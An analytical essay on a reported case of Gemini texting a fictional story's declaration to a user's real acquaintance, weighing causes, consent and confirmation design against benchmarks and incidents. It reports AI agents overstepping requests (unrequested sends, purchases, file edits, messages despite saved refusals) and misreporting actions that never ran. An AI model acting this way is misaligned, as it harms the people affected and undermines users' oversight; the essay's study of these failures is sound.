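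When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek's model replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and then edited the file. That interpretation was plausible, because people do say "Is there a better way to do this?" when they want someone to do it better.

The violation counts may be too high. An AI model made them, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven. The other three concerned edits to comments and documentation, which the person considered harmless. Counting only edits that changed how a program works would lower the total, possibly by almost half. Coding agents are also meant to edit code, so an unrequested edit is less surprising than an unrequested text to a colleague.

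*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) covers situations closer to texting. It uses the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn conversations, in which models operate simulated services including a messaging app and a social network. It counts calls that went beyond what the user had asked and that deleted something, spent money, reached other people or operated a vehicle. Extra calls don't affect the Berkeley benchmark's official score as long as the service ends up in the right state.

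In the 200 basic conversations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 17 of these unrequested calls and a smaller open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, made 48. The smaller model's count rose to 104 in conversations where the researchers had withheld a tool it needed. When a needed tool was missing, models often used a different tool with serious effects instead. Labelling the risky tools as destructive in their descriptions made no measurable difference to any of the eight models that received the labels.

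The researchers also had a scripted user answer the models' questions. Models often finish a task with an offer such as "Let me know if you'd like to add more notes!" In an early trial, the scripted user said yes to these offers, and the model Qwen3-8B went on to do work that wasn't part of the request. Gemini's offer to send the declaration may have started as a similar closing offer, which is harmless unless it involves another person.

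Models rarely asked permission before a risky call in these tests. Of 712 conversations that needed at least one risky call, no model completed more than 6 with the user's approval for every such call. Kovalenko and Redchych didn't test Gemini, but if it behaves similarly, the question A saw probably came from safeguards that Google had added rather than from general caution in the model.

Incidents outside the laboratory follow the same pattern. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents and found that in 261 of them the AI system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about 31 dollars. The journalist wanted only information, just as the Korean user wanted only advice about a crush when Gemini nearly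 sent a message. Because the collection contains only reported incidents, the numbers don't show how common such mistakes are.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls this kind of unrequested act "action overreach" and gives the example of an agent that phones the airport when the task didn't include a call. The attempted call to the National Human Rights Commission would fit the term well if the user's one-sentence account is right.

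In none of these experiments do a person and a model write a story together while a texting tool is available. It wouldn't be hard to run the same story with and without the tool, end it with a declaration in some runs and a poem in others, and count how often the model offers to send a text. That would separate the three hypotheses much better than the existing studies can.

### How the acquaintance could have become the recipient

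Even a good explanation of the offer would not explain the choice of recipient. "Send the declaration" doesn't name a recipient, so Gemini had to get one from somewhere.

Gemini may have made up a missing name itself. In some of the When2Call questions, Ross and colleagues removed a detail that the tool required, so that the right response was to ask for it. Several models asked more than half the time, but they also often called the tool with an invented detail. On a phone, an invented name would normally not result in a message unless it happened to match someone in the contact list.

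The simplest explanation is therefore that a name in the story matched one of A's contacts. The match needn't have been exact. If A had saved a colleague under a job title, a declaration addressed to some official might have contained the same title. AI Scroll's version, in which the declaration was for Xi Jinping, is harder to explain this way, because China's president was presumably not among A's contacts. If that detail is true, some part of the system substituted one of A's contacts for an addressee it couldn't reach.

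Gemini can draw on call and message logs, but these don't establish why it picked this contact. If it favoured the people A contacted most, it should have picked a friend or relative rather than someone A wasn't close to. But a colleague who had texted A the evening before could have been at the top of a list of recent contacts. A may also have tapped a name on the screen without noticing. There is no evidence for any of these explanations, and the name match is only the one that requires the fewest unlikely events.

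### The email that a user wanted to copy and paste

A complaint about email is a cleaner test of the difference between a draft and an instruction because it involves no fiction or mysterious contact. Workalizer's *Controlling Gemini in Google Workspace* describes a user who asked Gemini to "draft me an email to send to this website". Gemini prepared a draft, and the user wrote, "Just give it to me in copy paste format." Gemini then sent the email.

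The account is second-hand. Workalizer doesn't name the user, give a date or reproduce the conversation beyond the two requests. Its shorter version, *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission?*, adds no independent evidence. Neither version includes the recipient's address or makes clear whether the user could have touched a "Send" button on the draft.

If the two quotations are accurate, the user did not tell Gemini to send anything. The first request uses the word "send" only to explain what the draft is for. The second comes close to ruling out sending, since people ask for text they can copy when they intend to paste it themselves, and the word "just" makes this even clearer.

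Workalizer says Gemini had prepared an email linked to the user's Gmail account and took the request for another format as confirmation that it should go ahead. This is plausible and resembles A's story, in which the message also went out right after a reply that wasn't a yes. But Workalizer presents it as fact without any log to support it, and an accidental tap would also explain what happened.

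The blog's explanation of a Google help page is also weak. According to the page, the extension that connects Gemini to Gmail couldn't "create, draft, or send emails" for personal accounts. Workalizer argues that this limit applies only to the extension, and that Gemini's "core AI" can use the extension to send. That makes little sense, because a tool that can't send email doesn't gain the ability when a model calls it. A simpler explanation is that the limit on personal accounts may not have applied, since Workalizer describes the person as a user of Google Workspace, Google's paid office service. The help page could also have been out of date.

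To avoid a repeat, the blog passes on a suggestion from "a Google expert" to ask for plain text and add "Do NOT use the Gmail extension or send anything." This may well work, but someone who asks for a draft hasn't asked Gemini to send it, and shouldn't have to forbid it. In the other complaint that Workalizer retells, about a text to a manager, the user had reportedly forbidden Gemini to send messages, and it sent one anyway.

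### Could something else have sent the text?

The explanations so far assume that Gemini sent A's text. Google's Messages app has also sent texts to the wrong people, with no sign that Gemini was involved.

Android Authority's *Google Messages has a weird bug that’s sending old texts* (2026) reported on August 31 that the app was inserting old messages from unrelated conversations into new ones. A Pixel 9a owner wanted to confirm a dog's vet appointment, but the app sent an old text about a sensitive family matter. Another user said a message about sex went to their mother. The problem affected Pixel and Samsung phones, and restarting the phone or reinstalling the app didn't reliably help. On September 2, Google told Android Authority that it was rolling out a fix.

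PhoneArena's *Google Messages latest bug is exposing texts* (2026) found similar complaints on Reddit and described a video in which "We changed the door code" turns into "Bloody red porcupine". Android Authority warned that somebody may have staged the video. The fault itself is much better documented than A's case, because many users described the same thing and Google confirmed a fix.

The fault in the Messages app is still a poor explanation for A's text. The reports of it appeared seven months later and concern old messages, while Gemini had only just written the declaration, which had presumably never been in a text conversation before. The fault showed the wrong text to a person the user was already writing to, whereas A wasn't writing to the acquaintance, who received the same text that was in the chat with Gemini. A also said that Gemini first announced that it would send the text,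 which a fault in the Messages app couldn't explain.

The OECD's AI incident monitor lists a flaw, since patched, that could have let outsiders manipulate Gemini on Android. Nothing in the Korean reports suggests that an outsider was involved, but ruling that out would require Google's logs.

### Which records would tell the causes apart

The acquaintance's phone can show a text's wording and when it arrived, but not why it was sent. To tell the possible causes apart, someone would need to compare the chat with the log of Gemini's tool calls, including the step that turned a name into a phone number.

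| Possible cause | What the chat would contain | What the logs would contain |
|---|---|---|
| A asked for the text | A request to send, outside the story | A call with the declaration and the person A named |
| Gemini took the story for an instruction | A line of fiction right before the offer | A call with the declaration, and a recipient from the story |
| Gemini offered to send because the tool was available | No mention of delivery before the offer | A call with the declaration, and possibly a recipient whom A never mentioned |
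| The phone matched the wrong contact | A name or title similar to the acquaintance's | One name in the call and another person's number in the contact lookup |
| The Messages app was at fault | No offer to send | No call for this text, but a sent message in the app |

The second and third rows would be hard to tell apart using only one conversation. Google could rerun the chat many times with small changes, such as removing the line about a delivery, and see whether the offer still appeared. An outsider could try this too, but wouldn't have the same version of the model or A's contact list.

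Asking Gemini why it sent the text would be much less useful. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that models sometimes report the result of an action that never ran. In the researchers' setup, Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in 38.5 percent of the failed runs they examined. The rate depends heavily on the surrounding software, so it is weak evidence of how often the Gemini app does this. But an apology or a confident explanation in the chat is also generated text, and it can be wrong about what the phone did.

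## What counts as confirming a message

Google and A agree that Gemini asked before it texted the declaration of illegal entry to A's acquaintance, but they disagree about how A answered. Even if A tapped or said something, that may not have amounted to agreeing to the message.

### Four conditions

To validly confirm a message, a person must see the exact text and the recipient, understand that a real message will be sent, give an answer that means yes, and be able to refuse as easily as agree.

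Suppose a user has worked through three drafts of a message with Gemini, which then asks, "Shall I send it?" The user says yes, meaning the polite third draft, but the tool call contains the blunt second one. The user sincerely agreed, but couldn't see which draft Gemini would send.

A user who is making up a story might see the full message and the recipient's name and still think the question is part of the story. "Shall I send the declaration to Officer Park?" sounds like the next event in the plot, and a user who reads it that way says "yes" to mean "go on". This could easily have happened in a conversation like A's, which was hypothetical from the start.

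A's complaint is about an answer that didn't mean yes being taken as confirmation. A prompt with a large "Send" button and no "Cancel" also makes it harder to refuse than to agree. A countdown that sends the message unless the user intervenes has the same effect, because putting the phone down to think counts as agreeing.

The European Union's data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", which matches the four conditions fairly well. That law concerns the use of personal data and doesn't settle whether A agreed to a text.

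Checking all this separately for every text would be excessive. Someone who says "Text Mum that I'm running late" has already supplied the message and the recipient, and knows that a message will go out. A quick check for mishearing is enough. In A's case, Gemini wrote the text, reportedly brought up sending it, and may also have picked the recipient. A's only part in the decision was to answer the prompt, so that answer matters much more.

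### Google's argument

The two paraphrases of Google's reply differ in detail, but they come down to the same argument:

1. Gemini asks before it sends a text.
2. Gemini asked A.
3. A said "yes" or tapped "send".
4. Therefore, A agreed to the message.

The claim that Gemini always asks first is about its design, and Google's help page on texting doesn't mention a prompt. Google does warn that Gemini might make mistakes such as "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" when it uses screen automation, the feature that lets it operate other apps through their screens. A can't have been using that feature, because Google didn't announce it until February 25, 2026, in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*. But the warning makes it harder to assume that Gemini asks first in every case.

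The claim that Gemini asked A is the best supported of the three premises, because A says so too. The kind of question it asked is less clear. In Asia Business Daily's translation, Gemini "said it would send the declaration and asked for confirmation", which sounds like an announcement with a question attached. "Why would you send that?" is a more natural response to "I'll send the declaration now, okay?" than to "Do you want to send this text to Kim Minsu?" One translated sentence is weak evidence, but it suggests that the prompt may not have presented sending as A's decision.

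The claim that A said yes or tapped "send" has the least support. Google said only that this "may have" happened, and the claim seems to follow from the one about the design. If Gemini never sends a text without confirmation, and it sent this one, A must have confirmed it. That reasoning works only if the design never fails, and A was reporting a failure. Google would have to check the records of A's chat to rule out a failure.

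Even if the records contained a yes, Google would still need to show that it meant A had agreed. A well-known case involving another company's assistant shows how badly that inference can go wrong.

### The Echo in Portland

In May 2018, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that a family in Portland, Oregon, had asked Amazon to investigate after its voice assistant, Alexa, recorded a private conversation in their home and sent it to someone in their contact list. Danielle, who told the story and gave only her first name, had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system, according to Day (2018) in *Amazon's Alexa recorded and shared a conversation without consent, report says*.

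Danielle's family found out about the recording when one of her husband's employees called from Seattle, 176 miles away, and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. The employee had received the recording and sent it back to them, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*. "I felt invaded," Danielle said, adding that she would never plug the device in again.

*Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018) reported Amazon's explanation on May 24. The company's statement, printed in Mother Jones' *An Amazon Echo Recorded a Family's Private Conversation* (2018), describes a chain of mishearings. The Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, woke up because a word in the background sounded like "Alexa". It then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched more background talk to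 a name in the contact list and asked whether that name was right. It mistook something else the couple said for "right" and sent the recording.

Danielle said the device hadn't audibly notified her that it was recording or sending anything, according to Business Insider. Both accounts could be true, since the device can play a question aloud when nobody is listening.

None of the four conditions held in that house. The couple didn't know what the Echo was about to send or to whom, or even that there was a message. They hadn't answered its questions, and they couldn't refuse something they didn't know about. But the software had registered a command, a recipient and a confirmation, which completed the procedure.

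Google's argument would apply almost word for word to the Portland case, where Alexa asked before sending and registered a yes. If "the user said yes" means only that the software registered a yes, then all the premises were true in Portland and the conclusion was false. If it means that a person really gave that answer, a registered yes isn't enough to establish it. Either way, Google needs further evidence, such as a recording, the typed words, or a tap on an unambiguous button.

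Amazon called the chain of events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely. It was probably more likely than it sounds, because the four mishearings weren't independent. If they had been, and each had a 1 percent chance, all four would happen together once in 100 million times. But once the Echo had woken up by mistake, it treated whatever the couple said next as an answer to its questions, which made each later mistake much more likely. Adding another spoken question to such a system helps less than one might expect, because the same error-prone speech recognition interprets the answer.

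Google (2024) warned that Gemini can also activate by mistake after an accidental touch or a noise that sounds like "Hey Google", and that it then treats the input "like a normal activation". Accidental activation isn't needed to explain A's case, because A was already talking with Gemini, noticed the question and replied to it. The Echo case therefore shows that a company's records can contain a yes that nobody gave, but it doesn't make A's account more likely to be true.

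### How "Why would you send that?" could become a yes

Taken literally, A's reply is a request for a reason, but in context it is clearly an objection. A human assistant would have stopped and perhaps apologised. Software could have gone ahead for several reasons.

The crudest explanation is that some part of the system looked for particular words. The English version of the reply contains "send". The articles don't give the Korean, but an ordinary way to say it would be "Geugeol wae bonae?" ("Why send that?"). Without "wae" ("why"), the sentence is "Geugeol bonae", which can be a plain command, "Send that." If A was speaking and the speech recognition missed that one syllable, the objection would have become an instruction. A's actual words may have been different, and if A was typing, this explanation mostly doesn't apply.

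The software may also have sorted every reply into "yes" or "no", which would have forced it to treat a question as one or the other. A's reply doesn't contain "no", "stop" or "cancel", so a program that sends the text unless it finds a refusal would have sent it.

A language model that interprets the answer itself wouldn't be so limited, but it could still misinterpret it. In Lim and Neo's experiment with coding agents, some models edited files when the simulated user had only asked questions. In the email complaint that Workalizer retells, Gemini reportedly sent an email after the user asked for it "in copy paste format". In both cases, the model already had a likely next action, and the user then said something about that action without approving it. A's reply fits this pattern well.

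It's also possible that A's answer made no difference. A model can write a question and issue a tool call in the same turn. Unless other software holds the call back, the message goes out while the user is still reading the question. If the notice that Gemini had sent the text appeared only after A replied, A would reasonably have thought the reply caused Gemini to send it.

These explanations matter less if program code holds every text until the user taps a button, because a reply in words could not send it. But if Google Korea meant a spoken or typed "yes", as AI Scroll's paraphrase suggests, some part of Gemini must classify replies as confirming or not, and it will sometimes misclassify them.

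### What to do with an unclear answer

When an answer is unclear, a safe system holds the message and asks again, this time showing the full text and the recipient's name. If the second answer is also unclear, the system stops asking and leaves the draft in the chat. The user can still ask the system to send it.

We can calculate when asking again is worth the annoyance. Let *p* be the probability that the reply means yes, *H* the harm of a wrong text, and *c* the annoyance of being asked again, measured on the same scale. Sending at once has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is better than asking again only if that is less than *c*, or when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*H*. If a wrong text is a thousand times as bad as one more question, Gemini should be more than 99.9 percent sure that the user said yes before sending without asking again.

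The factor of a thousand is invented. It is probably too high for a "Running late" text to a spouse, and may be too low for a signed confession to a border crime sent to a colleague before dawn. "Why would you send that?" doesn't come close to 99.9 percent certainty that the user wants the message sent, on any sensible reading.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that the second answer is wrong. If the problem is misheard speech, as it was in Portland, it would be better to ask again in a different form, such as with a button.

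### When "eo" and "ne" mean yes

In Korean, short answers can be harder to interpret than A's long one, even though they look safer. Suppose Gemini asks a user aloud, "Bonaelkkayo?" ("Shall I send it?"), and the user answers "Ne." This is a polite yes when spoken with a falling tone, but with a rising tone it means "Sorry?" or "What?" The informal "eo" can likewise mean "yeah", but "Eo?" is closer to "Huh?", and speakers say a drawn-out "eo..." while thinking.

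In writing, a question mark conveys what intonation does in speech, but people often leave it out of casual messages. Speech recognition that transcribes words without punctuation would lose the difference too. To a model given only the transcript, "ne" after a question about sending would look just like a confirmation.

"Ne" can also be misread when it answers a negative question. If Gemini asks whether it should *not* send the text, "ne" normally means "don't send it." English speakers often say "no" to mean the same thing, so if the prompt was carelessly translated from English, Gemini could take the user's answer to mean the opposite.

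A reported a full sentence rather than a syllable. But a surprised Korean speaker could easily say "Eo? Geugeol wae bonae?" and later remember only the question about sending. If A was speaking, software that acted on the first syllable would have registered a "yes", and Google's record would contain it even though A was telling the truth about objecting. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is one way both sides could be honest and still disagree.

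### A tap that A may not remember

Even in the best case for Google, A could be honest and have tapped "send" by mistake. A may have been hurrying to object, early in the morning, after a chat about a made-up border crossing suddenly turned into an offer to text a real person. Users tap an arrow to submit a typed reply in the Gemini app, and Google Korea also mentioned a "send" button for the text itself. If both were on the screen, a startled person could easily have tapped the wrong one, or both.

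A would probably have looked back at the chat afterwards. A typed question stays in the chat, but a tap on a button may leave no written record. The chat would then contain Gemini's offer, A's question and a notice that the text had gone out. Anyone reading these in order would conclude that Gemini had ignored the question.

Google's own Messages app shows that accidental taps are a problem. Its Smart Replies are short suggested answers that appear above the text box, and tapping one used to send it at once. Li reports in *Google Messages saves you from accidental Smart Replies with ‘Tap to draft’* that some users turned the feature off to avoid sending messages by accident. Google has added an option that puts the suggestion in the text box, where the user can edit it before pressing send. But "Tap to send" is still the default, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages finally rolls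 out a better way to use Smart Replies* (2026).

If Gemini accepts only taps as confirmation, an accidental tap is probably the most likely explanation for A's text. If it also accepts answers in words, a misread reply seems about as likely.

If A hit "send" by mistake while trying to submit an objection, Gemini didn't ignore A's answer, but A didn't agree to send the text either. Google's conclusion that A agreed would be correct only if A had read the prompt, decided to send the text, perhaps as a joke, and then forgotten or regretted it. People do that, but the reports contain no sign that A did.

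How long A took to tap would help distinguish an accidental tap from a deliberate one. If A tapped half a second after the prompt appeared, A can't have read the declaration and the recipient's name first. A tap after twenty seconds would look more deliberate, though A might have spent those seconds typing.

### A text with no prompt at all

According to Workalizer's summary of the complaint about the medical draft, Gemini texted the draft to the user's manager without showing a confirmation prompt, despite a saved instruction not to send messages.

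A's case raises questions about what the prompt displayed and what the answer meant, but in this case Gemini reportedly sent the text without a confirmation prompt. A clearer question or better speech recognition wouldn't have helped, because Gemini skipped the confirmation step they would improve. Only software that blocks any text without a recorded approval could have stopped this one.

The saved instruction makes it worse because the user had already refused, in general terms and presumably while calm. Such a refusal should outweigh any doubtful sign of agreement later. At the least, Gemini should have pointed out the conflict: "You've asked me never to send messages. Do you want to make an exception?" But a saved instruction is probably just more text for the model to take into account, so the model can fail to follow it.

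The forum volunteer who explained how to revoke Gemini's SMS access also supplied a report for the user to paste into Gemini's feedback form. It describes the expected result well: the system "holds the draft and awaits explicit user confirmation". But it also states as fact that the system "bypassed user confirmation", when someone at Google would need to find out whether that happened. The attached system logs would be much more useful than the pasted text.

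The forum thread doesn't turn up in searches, so Workalizer's summary is the only evidence for the case. The user may have tapped a button without noticing the prompt, which would explain why they don't remember one. It would also explain why the saved instruction had no effect, if Gemini treated the tap as a newer instruction from the same user. But an accidental tap is a weaker explanation here than in A's case, because A remembers being asked.

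### A spoken yes, a typed yes and a button

Whether the user confirms by speech, typing or a button affects which of these failures can happen. With the button in the table below, the phone shows the full message and the recipient, and a tap sends exactly that message to that person. If the model changes a word or a number after the tap, the approval no longer counts and the user has to tap again.

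| Failure | Spoken yes | Typed yes | Button tied to the displayed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software mishears a word or picks up background talk | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| The user's "yes" belongs to a story | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Makes it less likely |
| The software takes a question or objection for a yes | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it |
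| A different draft or recipient replaces the one the user meant | Helps only if the assistant reads both aloud | Helps only if the chat shows both | Prevents it if the user reads the screen |
| The user touches the screen by accident | Prevents it | Mostly prevents it | Doesn't prevent it |
| The model sends the text without asking | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it if program code requires the tap |

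A typed yes, unlike a spoken one, leaves a record of the user's exact words. It would have prevented the Portland case, but it might not have helped A, because a typed question can still be misread. The user also types it in the same chat as everything else, including the story.

The button does better on most rows because the software doesn't have to interpret anything. A could have typed any objection, and the text would have stayed on the phone until A tapped the button. The button would also have stopped the informal medical draft from being sent, if program code enforced the rule and the user read the screen.

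Its weakness is that users can tap "Send" by accident. Designers can reduce that risk by placing "Send" well away from the arrow that submits a chat reply, making "Cancel" just as large, and ignoring taps in the first second after the prompt appears. Firefox already disables the button on some security prompts for a moment for this reason.

A button isn't practical for drivers, who shouldn't be reading a screen, or for blind users who rely on speech. The assistant could instead read them the message and the recipient's name, then require a phrase that people don't say by chance, such as "Send it to Minsu". Day notes that Amazon made a similar change after Alexa devices started laughing unprompted, replacing the phrase that triggered the laugh. A longer phrase would also remove most of the trouble with "eo" and "ne".

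Google already handles payments more strictly. It says that during screen automation, Gemini may pause and ask the user to "take control" to finalise a transaction in the app. For a message to a driver, Gemini only "aims to ask" for confirmation. If texts worked the same way as payments, Gemini would put the draft in the Messages app, addressed to the recipient, and the user would press send. This would add one tap to each text, but it would have given A a chance to delete the declaration.

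## Standing permission, approval of each message, and taking a message back

Many people don't want to press send on every text their assistant writes, and companies offer ways to avoid it. But the more an assistant can send without asking, the more it relies on permission the user gave earlier, perhaps months ago while setting up a phone.

### What a user agrees to

An assistant with access to a messaging app is technically able to read or send texts. A standing permission lets it send later texts without asking the user each time. Approval covers one text to one recipient.

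OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes connecting an app, which gives ChatGPT access, from the setting that controls when ChatGPT asks for approval. On "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes, and "Allow all actions" removes the prompts. When ChatGPT does ask, the user can choose "Allow once" or, in some cases, "Always allow". Withdrawing a standing permission doesn't disconnect the app, which the user has to do separately.

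When an Android app requests SMS permission, the phone asks whether the app may "send and view SMS messages", so a user who taps "Allow" has agreed to let the app send texts. But most people know this question from ordinary messaging apps, where they write each text and press send. They would naturally take it to mean that the app can send the texts they tell it to send. An assistant that writes texts and suggests recipients can do much more with the same permission.

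Google's reply to A, the Korean user, is consistent with this narrower reading. A had presumably given the Google app SMS permission at some point, since Gemini's Messages connection needs it. If that permission were enough, Google could have cited it, but the company instead suggested that A may have said yes to this particular text.

### Chris Boyd and OpenClaw

In the same weeks as the Korean complaints, Chris Boyd, an American software engineer, learned how much an agent can do with access alone. Bloomberg reported his case on February 4 in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reprints the article at length. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check its user in for a flight. Boyd began using it at the end of January, while he was snowed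 in at home in North Carolina. At first it emailed him a daily news digest at 5:30 a.m.

Boyd then gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. He said it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. He said he realised it was dangerous rather than buggy.

Boyd agreed to give OpenClaw access to iMessage, but the article doesn't explain what he wanted it to do there or whether he had set it to ask before sending. He may have wanted something like the news digest, but by text. The digest was a sensible use of standing permission, since it was one email a day, at a fixed time, to the person who had asked for it. Even if Boyd had told OpenClaw to send messages without asking, that wouldn't reasonably cover 500 of them, or any to people who had nothing to do with the task.

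People leave most limits of this kind unspoken. If I ask a friend to text my wife when the train is late, I don't add that one text is enough. An agent may not infer that limit, and the software around it enforces only limits someone has programmed.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines, and that the project is for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". He was talking about security in general, not Boyd's messages. His argument would be a weak defence in this case because Boyd is a software engineer who later wrote his own security patches. If someone like that didn't foresee the result, a warning in the guidelines can't show that users accepted it. Steinberger's other comment, that the software is "simply not done yet", seems a better explanation.

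Boyd's story is better documented than A's because he gave his name, spoke to a reporter, and described messages that his wife also received. But the article includes no logs and doesn't identify a cause. Judging by the number of messages, OpenClaw may have been stuck in a loop, perhaps treating its own messages to Boyd as new requests and answering them. Whatever the cause, a prompt before each message would have helped him a great deal, because he would have seen the problem after two or three prompts, with nearly all the messages still unsent.

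### Did ChatGPT send texts without approval?

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT's Mac app search, draft and send texts through Apple's Messages app. *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes "a security flaw" that lets ChatGPT send messages without the user's approval. The monitor marks the description as AI-generated and classifies the event as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than as a possible danger.

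According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients before it sends anything. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reported the same on the day of the release and added that OpenAI warns against granting persistent approval.

The claim probably comes from a known issue in OpenAI's guide to the plugin, summarised in iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). If a user has set a task to "Full access" or otherwise turned off approval prompts, Messages "may be unable to display the confirmation needed to send a message". OpenAI suggests switching to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me".

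This sounds like a fault that stops messages from going out. Sending needs a confirmation that the app can't show, so the text isn't sent. The suggested fix makes much more sense for a user whose texts aren't going out than for one whose texts are going out without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* interpreted the fault the opposite way, reporting that "certain tasks can disable the approval prompt" and that the safety mechanism therefore has a failure mode. The OECD entry's claim that ChatGPT sends texts without consent could easily have come from that interpretation, though it may have had another source. Neither The Next Web nor the OECD entry identifies anyone whose message was sent this way.

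So there is no good evidence that ChatGPT sent unapproved texts. But the name "Approve for me" suggests that software can do some of the approving, and iClarified doesn't make clear whether that includes texts. If it does, a user could choose OpenAI's suggested fix and still not see a message before it is sent.

When the ChatGPT plugin asks for approval to send a message, the user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option is a standing permission that removes the prompt for that conversation only. OpenAI warns that it also removes the final review before sending. To withdraw it, the user has to open the "Computer use" settings, select "Manage" next to Messages and remove the chat from a list. Forgotten permissions will probably pile up, because withdrawing one takes several clicks and giving it takes only one.

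Getting access in the first place takes much more work. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* lists separate steps for the message history, the names of contacts, automation tools and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens most of the computer's files to an app. Engadget concludes that "nobody would be installing the plugin by accident". That is probably right, but it shows only that the user wanted ChatGPT to work with their messages. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, points out that the other people in those conversations agreed to nothing. Even after all these steps, OpenAI requires the user to approve each text unless they opt out. Gemini's connection to Messages, by contrast, works automatically once the phone's permissions allow it.

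### Siri's setting for sending without asking

By default, Siri, Apple's voice assistant, repeats a dictated text and asks for confirmation before sending it. iPhone users can skip this step through an openly labelled setting. Rees (2026), in *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation*, explains how to turn on "Automatically Send Messages" in Siri's settings in iOS 27, the current iPhone software. Headphones, cars and home devices each have their own switch. Apple's *Listen and respond to messages with AirPods* describes a separate setting, "Reply Without Confirmation", for replies to messages that Siri reads aloud through AirPods.

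This is about as clear as a standing permission can be, because the setting's name describes what will happen, the user has to look for it, and it is off by default. Rees rightly warns readers to "make sure you don't accidentally send something you didn't mean to".

The permission is also narrow. A Siri user who turns it on normally dictates each message and names the recipient, so skipping the prompt means giving up a check for misheard words. It doesn't authorise Siri to compose a message and choose who receives it. If Google offered A the same setting and A turned it on, A could reasonably be said to have accepted the occasional garbled text. It would be a stretch to say that A had agreed to Gemini sending a declaration of illegal entry that A never dictated.

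Accounts differ on how quickly Siri sends the message. When Apple introduced the setting with iOS 16, MacRumors wrote that Siri would send messages "unless you ask to change or cancel", which implies a brief chance to stop it. OSXDaily's *How to Automatically Send Messages with Siri from iPhone Without Confirmation* says Siri sends the message "right away". A few seconds to cancel would have mattered to A, though they may not matter to someone dictating "on my way".

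According to a reply to *How do I disable 'Sent with Siri' in text messages on iPhone?* on Apple's support forum, the setting also makes Siri add "Sent with Siri" to the end of texts it sends automatically. Some users evidently dislike this, but the recipient at least gets a hint that nobody checked the wording.

### Whether asking each time protects people

Requiring approval of each message would be hard to improve on if people read every prompt. The best recent figures on whether they do are for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its ordinary mode, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97 percent.

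A high approval rate alone proves little, because a careful person will approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 are fine. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This suggests that they read some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

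Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in an artificial setting, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. That could explain much of the low overall figure, but less of the drop from 17 to 5 percent, because the setting was equally artificial throughout. However, Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Testers who click through everything quickly will reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may account for some of the drop.

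Texts should be easier to judge than commands. Even an experienced programmer can misread a line of code, but anyone can see the problem with a text to a colleague that confesses to a border crime. Most people also send far fewer than 50 texts in a sitting. So I expect users to catch more than 13.6 percent of bad texts, though perhaps not after months of approving routine messages like "Running late".

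Fatigue better explains the complaint about the medical draft, since that user may have tapped a prompt without reading it. It doesn't explain A's case well, because A noticed the prompt and objected to it.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Even if a company intends to ask every time, many of its users will grant a standing permission. They will often do so while annoyed and in the middle of something else, which is a bad time to decide what an agent may do from then on.

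The law firm Holland & Hart recommends that lawyers keep per-message approval on if they use AI with access to their texts. That is surely right for a lawyer who sends five such texts a day, but one who sends fifty may keep the setting on and still stop reading the messages before approving them.

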